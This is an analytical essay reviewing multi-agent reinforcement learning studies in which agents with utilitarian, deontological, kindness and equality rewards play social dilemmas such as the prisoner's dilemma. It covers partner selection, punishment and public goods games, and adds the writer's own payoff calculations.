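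Equality agents exploited cooperative partners in 15–20% of runs of the prisoner's dilemma, although this lowered their moral reward for the round from 1 to 0.4. In the stag hunt, they did so in 13% of runs.

Tennant and colleagues examined the last 20 moves of equality agents paired with utilitarian ones in the prisoner's dilemma. The equality agent always defected in 9% of runs and switched between cooperating and defecting in another 11%. When the researchers extended training to 50,000 rounds and reduced exploration more slowly, equality agents cooperated in every run with utilitarian, deontological and kindness partners.

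This takes so long because of how the reward works. Halfway through a normal run, the partner still moves at random half the time, so it cooperates in about 75% of rounds. An equality agent then scores on average only 0.3 more for cooperating than for defecting. The difference is always 1 for a utilitarian agent and 5 for a kindness agent, whatever the partner does.

Two equality agents defect against each other in half of their runs because mutual defection scores as highly as mutual cooperation, so neither has a reason to switch. Slow learning isn't the cause, so more training should make each pair more consistent without making cooperation more common.

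The equality agent is nevertheless the only one of the five moral agents that reliably protects itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a selfish opponent it defects and gets 2 points a round, while the others get 1. After longer training it also cooperates with cooperative partners. A designer who expects an agent to face both kinds of opponent might reasonably prefer it to the agents that did better in the main experiment, if it will rarely meet another equality agent.

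The mixed reward was meant to combine this caution with kindness, but with equal weights the agent behaved like a pure kindness agent in all three games. With these payoffs, the mixed reward is higher for cooperating with a defector than for defecting against one, so the agent has an incentive to accept exploitation.

Tennant and colleagues then varied β, the weight on equality, in steps of 0.2 against a selfish opponent. They report that the agent avoided exploitation only when β was above 0.8. The only such value they tested was 1, which is the equality agent. This threshold is higher than the 0.625 we would expect from the payoffs alone.

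The opponent's early exploration probably explains the gap. With β at 0.8, cooperation remains the better move until the opponent defects in more than 71% of rounds. Even an opponent that favoured defection from the start would need about 4,200 rounds to reach that level, and by then cooperation would have a large lead.

### The deontological agent's unexplained cooperation

The deontological reward gives no reason to cooperate with an opponent that has just defected, yet the selfish agent exploited the deontological agent in every run of the prisoner's dilemma.

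The agent's response to a defector depends on how the program breaks ties, and the paper does not state the rule. Picking the first move on a list could produce this constant cooperation, while picking at random would make the agent defect about half the time.

The study's appendix suggests that ties were broken at random. Against the fixed strategy that always defects, the deontological agent defected in half of the runs, and Tennant and colleagues explain that its reward "allows it to play randomly against a defector". But the same explanation should apply against a selfish learner that has learned to always defect, and the deontological agent cooperated with that learner in 100% of runs. Neither tie-breaking rule fits both results if the program applied it consistently.

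One possible explanation is that the program compared the agent's move with the opponent's current move instead of the opponent's previous move. A constant defector would then never trigger the penalty, so cooperation and defection would remain tied. A selfish learner cooperates at random early in training, so the agent would be penalized for defecting in every state, and cooperation would stay permanently ahead. This explanation would also fit the results against a random opponent in the appendix, which names the equality agent as the only moral agent that does not always cooperate.

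That explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for another discrepancy. According to the appendix, deontological agents received less moral reward against selfish opponents than against cooperative ones. Under either version of the rule they should receive more, because an opponent that seldom cooperates gives them fewer chances to be penalized. The study's code is public, so researchers could check it for the cause and rerun the experiment with the order of the two moves reversed.

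For now, the results indicate that the norm leads the deontological agent to cooperate with cooperative partners, since the penalty for defecting against them applies in every round. The norm as written does not explain why selfish agents can exploit the agent, which could have defected in response without penalty.

The tie-breaking rule would matter even in a correct program. If the agent defected whenever its moves were tied, it would play like tit-for-tat, and a selfish opponent could not keep exploiting it. But two such agents could get stuck in mutual defection when exploration ended. If they broke ties at random instead, they would soon both cooperate by chance, and the penalty would keep them cooperating, though a constant defector could still exploit each of them about half the time.

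### Welfare, equality and the worse-off player

Tennant and colleagues also measured three outcomes over the whole run. The collective return sums both players' points, the equality return sums each round's equality score, and the minimum return sums each round's lower payoff. Pairs of cooperative agents did best on all three in every game.

The utilitarian agents produced more total welfare than the selfish or equality agents. The deontological, kindness and mixed agents did not seek to maximise total welfare but produced just as much of it, because each defection in these games lowers the total.

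The totals include the early random moves, so they understate how much the agents differ by the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always cooperated would collect 60,000 points together, and two that always defected would collect 40,000. With the study's exploration schedule, even agents that favoured these moves from the first round would average about 55,000 for the cooperating pair and 45,000 for the defecting pair.

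Another weakness of the equality return is that two selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma can score as well on it as two cooperative ones. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the equality reward was less effective at producing equality than the other moral rewards. That holds when the partner is cooperative. But against a selfish opponent, the equality agent defects and both players get 2 points, while a cooperative agent gets 1 and its opponent 4.

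The study reports the highest collective return in the volunteer's dilemma and the lowest in the stag hunt, although mutual cooperation is worth 8 points a round in the first and 10 in the second. The ranking makes more sense relative to the range of totals possible in each game, which the study's colour charts use as their scale.

The minimum return is the most useful of the three for detecting exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it adds 3 points for a round of mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and only 1 when one player exploits the other. A pair with one cooperative and one selfish agent therefore scores lower on this measure than a pair of selfish agents, even though the mixed pair earns more points in total.

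### One partner for the whole run

Each agent in the main experiment learned and played with only one partner. A utilitarian agent that cooperates with a kindness agent in the last round might do so unconditionally or only because its partner has just cooperated, and its final moves would look the same either way. The rewards make unconditional cooperation likely for most of these agents, but the experiment did not pair trained agents with new partners to check.

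The agents also could not leave a partner. A cooperative agent paired with a selfish one had to play all 10,000 rounds with it, and the selfish agent could exploit the cooperative one without risking its own reputation.

Tennant and colleagues proposed partner selection as a next step. They expected utilitarian agents to do well with it, because these agents receive more moral reward from cooperative partners and so have an incentive to choose them. They were less sure about equality agents, which occasionally exploit their partners and might drive other moral agents away.

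## Selfish learners who choose their partners

Selfish agents can learn to cooperate without any moral reward if they can choose whom to play. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained populations of twenty selfish agents on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. When the program paired the agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never learned anything else. When the agents chose their own partners, most games eventually ended in mutual cooperation.

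### Choosing by the last move

Each round begins with a selection step, in which every agent sees the last move of each of the other nineteen and picks one of them as a partner. The chosen agent cannot refuse, and several agents may pick the same partner. Each pair then plays a single game, in which each player sees only the other's last move. Picking a partner earns no points, so an agent has to use the games that follow to learn whom to pick.

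Each agent uses one neural network to pick partners and another to play. The agent explores 10% of the time when picking and 5% of the time when playing. Because the playing network sees only one past move, the agent can learn only four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or the reverse of tit-for-tat.

Anastassacos and colleagues describe four phases, averaged over 14 runs. At first the agents pick partners with little regard for their records, so a good record brings no benefit and nearly all agents learn to defect. By about episode 2,500 they have learned to pick partners who cooperated last time, but mostly to exploit them. Exploitation falls steeply from about episode 5,000, as agents learn to defect against partners who have just defected. Tit-for-tat then spreads. By episode 10,000 mutual cooperation is the most common outcome, and about 90% of the chosen partners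 cooperated in their previous game. The population settles after about episode 15,000, with tit-for-tat as the most common strategy.

An agent with a cooperative record earns more reward because it plays more games. Each agent picks one partner per round, so on average it plays two games, one with the partner it picked and one with an agent that picked it. In a population that has learned to cooperate and to avoid defectors, a cooperator earns about 6 points per round. A defector whom nobody picks plays only one game and earns at most 4 points, or 1 if its partner retaliates. Cooperators don't have this advantage early in training, because most of the agents that pick them exploit them, and they earn nothing from those games.

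When a tit-for-tat agent defects against a defector, the others see only the defection, and fewer of them pick the agent in the next round. Agents that always cooperate don't lose partners this way, and they still benefit when others retaliate. Around episode 7,500 they earned more than the tit-for-tat agents, although Anastassacos and colleagues argue that cooperation would not have emerged without tit-for-tat.

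The result also depends on how much the agents explore. With more exploration, the population passed through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little, it failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### Who needs to see what

The 2019 experiment makes the strong assumption that every agent knows what every other agent did last. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, kept the selection step but let each agent remember only how others had last behaved towards it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% of games. It rose above 40% when both the chosen agent and the agent that chose it used the game to update their choice of partners.

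The researchers then had one randomly chosen observer watch each game and remember both players' moves. In populations of 30, over 90% of games now ended in mutual cooperation, so one observer per game may be enough to get selfish learners to cooperate.

Giving agents more information can also reduce cooperation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained populations of 32 selfish agents that could choose any partner, in a milder prisoner's dilemma than the 3/0/4/1 game. In some populations, agents saw only their partner's past moves. In others, they also saw a number that identified the partner. When agents saw one past move and the partner's identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of games. Son and colleagues explain that identities let exploiters find the agents that always cooperate and avoid those that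 retaliate. In the 2019 experiment, an exploiter could not distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat agent that had just cooperated. When agents saw five or ten past moves and the identity, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and the difference from populations without identities was no longer statistically clear.

### Why the agents must differ

A partner's record is useful only if it helps to predict the partner's next move. Russell and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical condition for policy-gradient learners. In their model, an agent's strategy is a single number, its probability of cooperating, and the agent does not react to what its partner does. Agents therefore cannot retaliate, so cooperating can benefit an agent only by bringing it better partners.

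An agent plays a short episode of games, and after each game a fixed rule decides whether it keeps its partner. Out-for-Tat keeps a pair together only if both cooperated, and Reverse Out-for-Tat only if both defected. Otherwise, the agent draws a new partner at random. A partner's cooperation is worth b points to the agent, and defecting brings the agent c extra points whatever the partner does. The 3/0/4/1 game has b = 3 and c = 1. Russell and colleagues used b = 3 and c = 0.1 in their simulations, which makes defection much less tempting.

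Suppose an episode lasts two games, and compare two populations that cooperate half the time on average. In the uniform population, every agent cooperates with probability 0.5. In the varied population, half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. The agent's first move affects the probability that its partner in the second game will cooperate:

| Population | Agent's first move | Out-for-Tat | Reverse Out-for-Tat |
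|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Cooperate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | Defect | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Varied | Cooperate | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Varied | Defect | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the varied population under Out-for-Tat, an agent that cooperates has a 50% chance of having met a cooperator, whom it keeps. Otherwise it draws again, with another 50% chance, so its total chance of ending up with a cooperator is 75%. An agent that defects always draws again, so its chance is 50%. Under the reverse rule, a defecting agent may get stuck with another defector, while a cooperating agent always gets a new partner. Under both rules, cooperating first raises the chance of a cooperative partner by 25 percentage points. In the uniform population, keeping a partner who has just cooperated brings no benefit, because that partner is no more likely than anyone else to cooperate again.

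With b = 3, those 25 points are worth 0.75 in the second game. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 0.1 in each game, and in the second it earns nothing in return because the episode ends there. The learner adds the two comparisons, which favours cooperation by 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 in the varied population and defection by 0.2 in the uniform one.

For two-game episodes, Russell and colleagues prove that the average learner moves towards cooperation only if

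b × variance > 2c

The variance is the average squared distance between the agents' probabilities of cooperating and the population mean. It is 0 in the uniform population and 0.25, the highest possible value, in the varied one. The condition is the same for both selection rules. If pairs always stay together or always separate, an agent's move does not affect its next partner, and the average learner drifts to full defection.

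In the 3/0/4/1 game the variance would have to exceed 2/3, which is impossible, so two games are too few for selection alone to make cooperation earn more than defection. Longer episodes relax the requirement. Suppose an agent in the varied population always cooperates and has found another cooperator under Out-for-Tat. If it defects once, it gains 1 point and loses its partner. It then meets one defector on average before it finds another cooperator, and so loses 3 points.

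As the agents in this model become more cooperative, they become more alike, and the variance falls until cooperating no longer benefits them. The average learner therefore stops short of full cooperation.

Real learners deviate from this average because their moves and partners vary by chance. Russell and colleagues added this randomness to the model and compared it with simulations of 1,000 agents. Under both selection rules, the population split into one cluster near full cooperation and another near full defection. An agent's strategy changes very little once its probability of cooperating is close to 0 or 1, so agents that get there tend to stay. The researchers prove that the model has at least one stationary distribution, a spread of strategies that no longer changes over time. They infer the two clusters from the form this distribution can take, and from numerical solutions and simulations.

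Chance can also create the variance that cooperation needs. In one simulation, a cooperative cluster formed even though the starting variance was 0.05, below the threshold of about 0.067. In another, all agents started with the same probability of 0.5. A higher learning rate made their strategies spread out fast enough to support a cooperative cluster, although the mathematical model was less accurate at higher rates. The condition describes the average pressure on the agents at a given moment, so a population that doesn't meet it at the start may still learn to cooperate.

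The theory takes the selection rule as given, but selfish agents can learn one. In *Defection at First Sight* (2026), Russell, Leung and Turrini studied agents that start with no information about their partners. In the first games with a partner, the agents learned to defect and stay with them whatever happened. In later games, they adopted tit-for-tat and left partners who defected.

### Adding punishment

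A tit-for-tat agent can punish only by defecting, which damages its own record. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, gave agents a separate way to punish. Under direct punishment, each player decides after a game whether to punish its partner. Under third-party punishment, two agents that took no part in the game decide instead.

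The main experiments used populations of five agents, which played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. In some populations each agent picked a partner at the start of an episode, and in others the program paired agents at random. Every agent had a public reputation, a running total that rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. Punishing a defector ("just punishment") added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3.

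An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got some of its points back. When the refund was 7, leaving a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish and all of them ended in defection, even when the agents could choose partners by reputation.

This failure is surprising after the 2019 result, but the two experiments differ in several ways. A running total may be a weaker incentive than a record of the last move, because a single defection hardly changes the total after thousands of rounds. Dasgupta and Musolesi also compared only populations with some form of punishment, so their main results do not show what partner selection would have done alone.

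With a refund of 12, a just punishment earned the punisher 2 points, and every population learned to cooperate. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together led to the most. But populations with direct punishment and partner selection collected the most points, and those with both kinds of punishment collected the fewest. The punisher and its target together lose 1 point from each just punishment and 13 from each unjust one. Agents with direct punishment learned to stop punishing cooperators, but agents with third-party punishment never stopped completely.

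Partner selection increased cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed out cycles in which defection and punishment rose and fell. Under third-party punishment, it slightly slowed the move to cooperation. In all populations, agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time. They did not favour punishers in general, although agents with direct punishment came to favour those that punished defectors.

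The larger refund is close to a moral reward. The designer decides that defectors deserve punishment and rewards agents for punishing them, so these agents no longer learn from the payoffs of the dilemma alone.

### A selfish baseline for moral rewards

If agents trained on a moral reward choose their partners and cooperate in 90% of games, the reward may have contributed little, because selfish agents might have done the same. To measure the reward's effect, researchers need to train a population of selfish agents under identical conditions. They cannot take the baseline from another study, because mutual cooperation among selfish agents ranged from under 20% to over 90% in the experiments of Leung and colleagues, depending mainly on what the agents could observe.

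The baseline for a mixed population, such as the sixteen agents of the 2024 experiment, should be a population without any moral agents. Comparing the selfish members of the mixed population with the moral ones is not enough, because each group changes the other's incentives. In the two-game model with b = 3 and c = 0.1, for example, suppose 8% of agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. The variance is then about 0.074, just enough to give a selfish newcomer a reason to cooperate. Its cooperation would be partly an effect of the moral agents' rewards.

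Researchers could also remove partner choice after training and let the agents keep learning with random partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents should gradually return to defecting, while utilitarian agents would still earn more moral reward by cooperating.

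## Sixteen agents with nine kinds of reward: the 2024 population experiment

In the 2023 experiment, the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents all learned to cooperate, and their behaviour looked much the same. Clear differences appeared in 2024, when Tennant and colleagues put these agents into mixed populations and let them choose their partners. Populations with many utilitarian or kindness agents cooperated most. The deontological agents also cooperated almost all the time, but they tended to pick partners who defected, and they earned fewer points than any other type.

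### Nine populations of sixteen

The experiment uses nine rewards: the selfish agent's own game reward, four prosocial rewards (utilitarian, deontological, kindness and equality) and their antisocial opposites (anti-utilitarian, malicious deontological, aggression and inequality).

Every population contains all nine types. Eight of the sixteen agents share one reward, and the other eight agents each have a different one. A "utilitarian majority" is therefore exactly half of the population. Tennant and colleagues trained each of the nine possible populations 20 times.

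Training lasts 30,000 episodes of sixteen games, one started by each agent. Every game is a single round of the 3/0/4/1 prisoner's dilemma. As in the 2019 experiment with selfish agents, each agent picks a partner based on the other agents' last moves, and agents picked more often play more games.

An agent's picking network learns only from games the agent started, while its playing network learns from all its games. Both learn from the agent's own reward, so a deontological agent chooses partners by the moral reward they bring and ignores its points.

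A poster by Tennant and colleagues shows the milder payoffs of the 2023 study, but the published results fit only the 3/0/4/1 game. In some populations, the lower of the two payoffs averages less than 1, which is impossible in the 2023 game, where no player can get less than 1.

### How much each population cooperated

| Majority | Cooperation at the end | Most typical games |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | About 70% | Mutual cooperation |
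| Kindness | About 70% | Mutual cooperation |
| Deontological | About 60% | The chosen partner exploits the agent that picked it |
| Equality | Below 60% | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection, about equally |
| Inequality | Similar to equality | More exploitation than under an equality majority |
| Selfish | Not stated as a number | Exploitation |
| Malicious deontological | Not stated as a number | Exploitation |
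| Aggression | Low | Mutual defection |
| Anti-utilitarian | Lowest of all | Mutual defection |

With a utilitarian majority, cooperation stayed around 60% for the first 10,000 episodes and settled at 70% after about episode 13,000. With a kindness majority, it was high early on, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000, and then recovered to 70%. With a deontological majority, it dropped to 60% within the first 1,000 episodes and stayed there, although the deontological agents themselves had learned to cooperate almost every time.

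Tennant and colleagues suggest that the kindness agents defected for a while because defection made other agents more likely to pick them. This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the aggression agents, which cooperated a lot before they settled on defection. If defecting attracted partners, aggression agents should have defected from the start. Both types at first acted contrary to a very simple reward, so the cause may lie in how the networks learn.

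Anti-utilitarian agents settled on defection faster than utilitarian agents settled on cooperation. The researchers attribute this to the payoffs for defecting, but the two rewards are exact mirror images, and the better move is worth 2 points more in both. The sign of the rewards may matter more. An agent whose rewards are all negative soon finds that any move it tries is worse than its initial estimate, so it tries the other move too. An agent whose rewards are all positive can get stuck on the first move that brings a reward, as the utilitarian pairs did in 2023 when exploration was low. Deontological agents, whose reward is never positive, also learned very quickly.

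### Did cooperation spread?

In a population with a prosocial majority, eleven of the sixteen agents (69%) have a prosocial reward, so a cooperation rate of 70% could arise without any agent influencing another.

This comparison is rough, because the equality agent does not cooperate reliably. With a utilitarian or kindness majority, ten agents cooperate nearly always (97.5% of their moves, allowing for exploration). Suppose the selfish agent cooperates in 10% of its moves, and the anti-utilitarian and aggression agents in 2.5%, only through exploration. The equality, inequality and malicious deontological agents would then need to cooperate about 43% of the time to bring the average to 70%. That is plausible, since none of their rewards favours defection in every situation.

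The paper's appendix supports this reading. Apart from the selfish agents, which Tennant and colleagues analyse separately, most types cooperated about as much in one population as in another. For example, a utilitarian agent kept cooperating when surrounded by antisocial agents, and an aggression agent kept defecting when surrounded by kind ones. Only the equality and inequality agents behaved clearly differently depending on the population.

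Counting agents gives each one the same weight, but popular agents play more games. Half of all moves come from the agents picking a partner, and half from the partners they pick. Each agent picks once per episode, so the first half reflects the make-up of the population. If 11 of the 16 agents cooperate when they pick, the overall rate would be about 84% if they always picked cooperators and 34% if they always picked defectors. A rate of 70% implies that the chosen partners cooperated about 71% of the time, hardly more often than if partners were picked at random. The 60% rate under a deontological majority implies that they cooperated about 51% of the time.

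The lower of the two payoffs in each game gives a further check. It is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for exploitation. Tennant and colleagues report an average of around 1.5 for the utilitarian and kindness majorities, and between 0.5 and 1 for the deontological one. Combined with the cooperation rates, these averages imply roughly the following shares of games:

| Majority | Mutual cooperation | Exploitation | Mutual defection |
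|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian or kindness, estimated | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| The same 70% cooperation with random pairing | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Deontological, estimated | 20–30% | 60–80% | 0–10% |
| The same 60% cooperation with random pairing | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The estimates could be wrong by several percentage points, because they rest on rounded figures and assume that the cooperation rate counts both moves in every game. Even so, partner selection seems to have done little to bring cooperators together in the two most cooperative populations. With a deontological majority, it led to much more exploitation than random pairing would have.

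Exploitation was common even among equality agents. In this game the equality score is 0 when one player exploits the other and 1 otherwise, so its average is the share of games without exploitation. The average was highest when equality agents were the majority, but it did not exceed 0.7, so at least 30% of games involved exploitation.

### Which partners each reward favours

In the all-selfish populations of 2019, every agent gained by picking a cooperator, so they all preferred partners with a good record. Most of the moral rewards do not create this incentive. The next table gives the average reward per game for an agent that has learned the best move for its type but still explores 5% of the time. The values are calculated from the reward formulas, not measured, and assume a partner that always cooperates or always defects.

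| Type | Learned move | With a cooperator | With a defector | Better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | 3.975 | 0.975 | Cooperator |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | 5.95 | 3.95 | Cooperator |
| Deontological | Cooperate | −0.125 | 0 | Defector |
| Kindness | Cooperate | 4.875 | 4.875 | Either |
| Equality | Match the partner | 0.975 | 0.975 | Either |
| Anti-utilitarian | Defect | −4.05 | −2.05 | Defector |
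| Malicious deontological | Defect against cooperators | 4.875 | 0 | Cooperator |
| Aggression | Defect | 4.875 | 4.875 | Either |
| Inequality | Do the opposite of the partner | 0.975 | 0.975 | Either |

Only three of the nine types gain by picking cooperators, and two of those gain by exploiting them. Only Utilitarian agents both look for cooperators and cooperate with them. Kindness agents gain nothing by choosing one partner over another, which may be why partner selection helped so little when they were the majority.

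The choices that Tennant and colleagues observed mostly fit the table. Malicious deontological agents often picked deontological and kindness agents and avoided selfish ones. In the population with a deontological majority, the anti-utilitarian agent avoided that majority and tended to pick the aggression agent. One exception was that aggression agents avoided selfish partners in the population with a selfish majority, although their reward gives them no reason to.

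Most other types in that population picked selfish agents about as often as they picked anyone else, so a selfish agent could defect in most of its games without losing many partners.

### Why deontological agents choose defectors

The best a deontological agent can do is avoid the 5-point penalty for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate.

A trained agent has learned not to defect against a partner that has just cooperated, but with 5% exploration it still does so by accident 2.5% of the time. It therefore loses an average of 0.125 points per game with such a partner, but nothing with a partner that has just defected, whatever it does. Tennant and colleagues describe defectors as the safest choice for these agents but do not calculate the difference, which follows from their settings.

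The difference is much larger at the beginning. An agent that still defects in half of its games loses 2.5 points on average with a cooperative partner, twenty times as much as later. Its picking network can therefore learn to avoid cooperators before its playing network has learned to cooperate with them. Because exploration never stops, a smaller loss remains, and it is enough to maintain the preference.

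The picking network doesn't take into account the points an agent loses through this choice. A deontological agent that cooperates earns 3 points with another cooperator and none with a defector. The agent therefore gives up about 3 points per game to avoid an average penalty of 0.125.

The deontological agents cooperated almost every time, even with the defectors they picked as partners, which made their avoidance of cooperators more damaging. Their reward didn't require this, since both moves earn 0 after a partner has defected. They may have cooperated with defectors because they learned with neural networks. The 2023 agents stored separate estimates for each state, but a network uses the same weights for all states. When a penalty lowers its estimate for defecting against cooperators, its estimate for defecting against defectors may fall too.

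With a deontological majority, the deontological agents mostly picked the anti-utilitarian agent and the aggression agent, which consistently defected against them. Many antisocial agents also learned to pick deontological partners. No agent penalised the exploiters, and the deontological agents kept choosing them anyway. Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour "self-sabotaging". It is like that of a person who makes no promises for fear of breaking one, and so spends time only with people they owe nothing.

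A smaller penalty would not help, because the agent would still lose points when playing a cooperator and none when playing a defector. Adding a small bonus for cooperating with a partner that had just cooperated would help. Once the bonus exceeded 0.13 points, the agent would do better with cooperators than with defectors. The problem therefore comes from expressing the norm only as a penalty, and a designer could avoid it without giving up the norm.

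Adding the agent's points to the penalty should also work. A deontological agent would then get about 2.9 per game for cooperating with a cooperator and about 1 for defecting against a defector. It would have a reason to pick cooperators and to retaliate when a partner defected. Tennant and colleagues plan to study combinations of moral and selfish motives, but the 2024 experiment did not include any.

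### Points and moral rewards by type

Prosocial agents generally earned fewer points than selfish and antisocial ones, and deontological agents earned the fewest. The paper shows the totals only as shades of colour, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge. Anti-utilitarian and aggression agents scored especially high in populations with a deontological majority. If four deontological agents pick the same aggression agent in one episode, it earns 16 points from those games and they earn none.

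Ranking the agents by moral reward gives a very different order. Deontological agents did well by their own standard in many populations, particularly when they were the majority, because they rarely broke their norm and their reward ignores whatever else happened to them. In the population with a deontological majority, the anti-utilitarian agent earned many points but little moral reward. Exploiting a cooperator produces a combined total of 4 points, and its moral reward is higher for the total of 2 that comes from mutual defection.

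All the prosocial types except the deontological one collected the most moral reward in populations with an antisocial majority. Kindness agents collected little when the majority was prosocial. The totals cover all of an agent's games, and antisocial agents often picked prosocial partners, which gave those partners more games. Suppose all eight malicious deontological agents in a population pick the one kindness agent. It gets 40 points of moral reward for cooperating in those eight games, and no game points if they all exploit it. In a population with a prosocial majority, a kindness agent plays about two games per episode and gets 10 points of moral reward. Moral reward per game would be a better measure of how well an agent follows its principle, although it still wouldn't show whether the agent was exploited.

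The prosocial agents' low scores had no further effect in this experiment, because every agent kept the same kind of reward throughout. They would matter if designers copied whichever agents earned the most. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) finds a similar danger in a mathematical model of people whose preferences spread when they bring material success. An AI that commits its users to cooperating helps people who want to cooperate with each other, but it also exposes them to selfish people who remain free to defect. Selfishness can then spread at the expense of the preferences that made the AI useful.

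### Selfish agents under a moral majority

Selfish agents learned to defect most of the time in nearly every population. They cooperated slightly more than the 5% that Tennant and colleagues treat as chance, but the true chance level is 2.5%, since random moves are split evenly between cooperation and defection. With a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training.

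The researchers think that selfish agents cooperate a little to attract partners, but their published algorithm gives the agents only a weak reason to do so. When the playing network updates its estimate for a move, it uses the reward from that game and the value of the next state, which is the move the partner has just made. Both players move at the same time, so the agent's own move cannot affect that state. If several agents pick the same partner, that partner averages its errors over the games instead of adding up the rewards. A good reputation can bring an agent more games, but the update does not credit the cooperative move that earned the reputation. The agent might still learn from it indirectly, for example if a run of cooperation coincides with better treatment by its partners.

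The exception is the equality majority, under which the selfish agent cooperated in nearly 40% of its moves. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40% of the time. That explanation is incomplete, because against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time regardless of whom it meets, defecting earns 2.2 points on average and cooperating earns 1.2.

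Equality agents may instead have responded to the selfish agent's record. They score best when they match their partner's move, which they can do by copying its last move if that predicts its next one. A selfish agent would then face eight partners that play something close to tit-for-tat, and would get 3 points a game while both sides cooperate and 1 while both defect. None of the other prosocial types retaliates reliably. However, the selfish agents of 2023 failed to learn cooperation even with a partner that always played tit-for-tat, so this explanation needs testing, for example by measuring how often equality agents cooperate with partners that have just cooperated and with partners that have just defected.

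The average may also hide large differences between runs. Each population with an equality majority has one selfish agent, so the average covers 20 agents. All of them might cooperate 40% of the time, or eight might cooperate almost always and twelve almost never. The exact figure is also uncertain, because an early version of the paper by Tennant and colleagues reported about 50%, although the equality majority stood out in both versions.

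An equality majority also makes a selfish agent cooperate more than a utilitarian majority does, but the majority's own cooperation falls by much more than the selfish agent's gain. The selfish agent's cooperation rises from about 10% to about 40%, which adds roughly 2 percentage points to the average over all sixteen agents. The eight majority agents cooperate 40% of the time instead of 97.5%, which lowers that average by about 29 points.

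The experiment did not include a population made up only of selfish agents, so it cannot show whether the moral agents made selfish ones more cooperative. They may have made them less cooperative, since selfish agents cooperated far less in the 2024 experiment than in the 2019 one. Cooperation in 2019 depended on tit-for-tat. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents in 2024 cooperated with almost anyone, so other agents could gain by exploiting them. But the two experiments also differ in population size and possibly in details of the learning method.

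### Sixteen agents, one game and one remembered move

All nine populations have sixteen agents, so the experiment varies the mix of rewards but not the size of the group. Size could matter, especially for the deontological agents. If every agent tries to cooperate and defects only by accident, the chance that at least one possible partner has just defected is 32% with fifteen possible partners and 92% with 99. So a deontological agent in a large population could nearly always find a partner that has just defected and therefore carries no risk of a penalty. Choosing such partners would do little harm among cooperators, since a partner that had defected by accident would almost certainly cooperate next time. It would be harmful if the population also contained agents that defect on purpose.

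In a larger population, agents would also find it harder to observe everyone, and the network that picks partners would need one input for every possible partner. In his doctoral project, Chiva Gil is investigating an alternative where observers assign reputations according to a social norm. Under such a norm, observers could judge a defection against an exploiter differently from a defection against a cooperator. The agents in the 2024 experiment can't make this distinction because they don't see whom a move was against.

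Tennant and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, in which a utilitarian agent should always cooperate. In the version of Chicken where the total payoff is highest when only one player defects, a utilitarian agent should sometimes defect, and its advantage over the other prosocial agents might disappear or grow.

Every game also has two players. A deontological agent can avoid cooperators only because it picks a single partner at a time, and an aggression agent can exploit only its current partner. If all sixteen agents played in the same game, none could choose its partners, and each defection would affect the other fifteen at once.

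## Moral rewards when many players share one game

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes the public goods game as a generalisation of the prisoner's dilemma to groups. Each of n players has one point to contribute or keep, and the common pot is multiplied by r and split equally. A contributor gives up 1 point and gets r/n back from it, so the game is a dilemma when r is between 1 and n.

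With r = 1.5 and only two players, the game is the 3/0/4/1 prisoner's dilemma in different units. If both players contribute, each ends with 1.5 points, and if neither does, each ends with 1. If only one contributes, that player ends with 0.75 and the other with 1.75. Multiplying these payoffs by 4 and subtracting 3 gives 3, 1, 0 and 4. Adding players while r stays at 1.5 therefore shows what happens to the moral rewards as a familiar dilemma grows. Thresholds and estimates below without a named source are new calculations from the reward formulas, not experimental results.

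### How much weight the other players' payoffs need

Each contribution raises the group's total payoff by r − 1, which is 0.5 points here, whether the group has two members or two hundred. An agent trained on the utilitarian reward, the sum of all payoffs, should therefore contribute in a group of any size.

A designer may prefer an agent that puts more weight on its own points. The reward could then be the agent's own payoff plus w times the total payoff of the others. Contributing costs the agent 1 − r/n and brings the others (n − 1)r/n between them, so it pays when

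w > (n − r) / (r(n − 1))

If the reward uses the others' average payoff instead of their total, the factor n − 1 drops out, and w has to exceed (n − r)/r. For r = 1.5 the thresholds are:

| Players | Gain from contributing under the full sum | Weight needed on the others' total | Weight needed on the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 9.67 |

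The weight needed on the others' total payoff rises with n because the contributor gets back less of its own point. It never has to exceed 1/r, or 0.67, because as the group grows, the contributor's net cost approaches 1 point and the others' total gain approaches 1.5. The weight needed on their average payoff has no upper limit, because each player's share of a contribution keeps shrinking. In a group of sixteen, a contribution costs the contributor 0.91 points and brings each other player only 0.09.

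An agent that weights the others' average payoff as heavily as its own would contribute in a pair but not in a group of four. In a pair there is only one other player, so the total and the average of the others' payoffs are the same, and no test in pairs could show which one the designer used.

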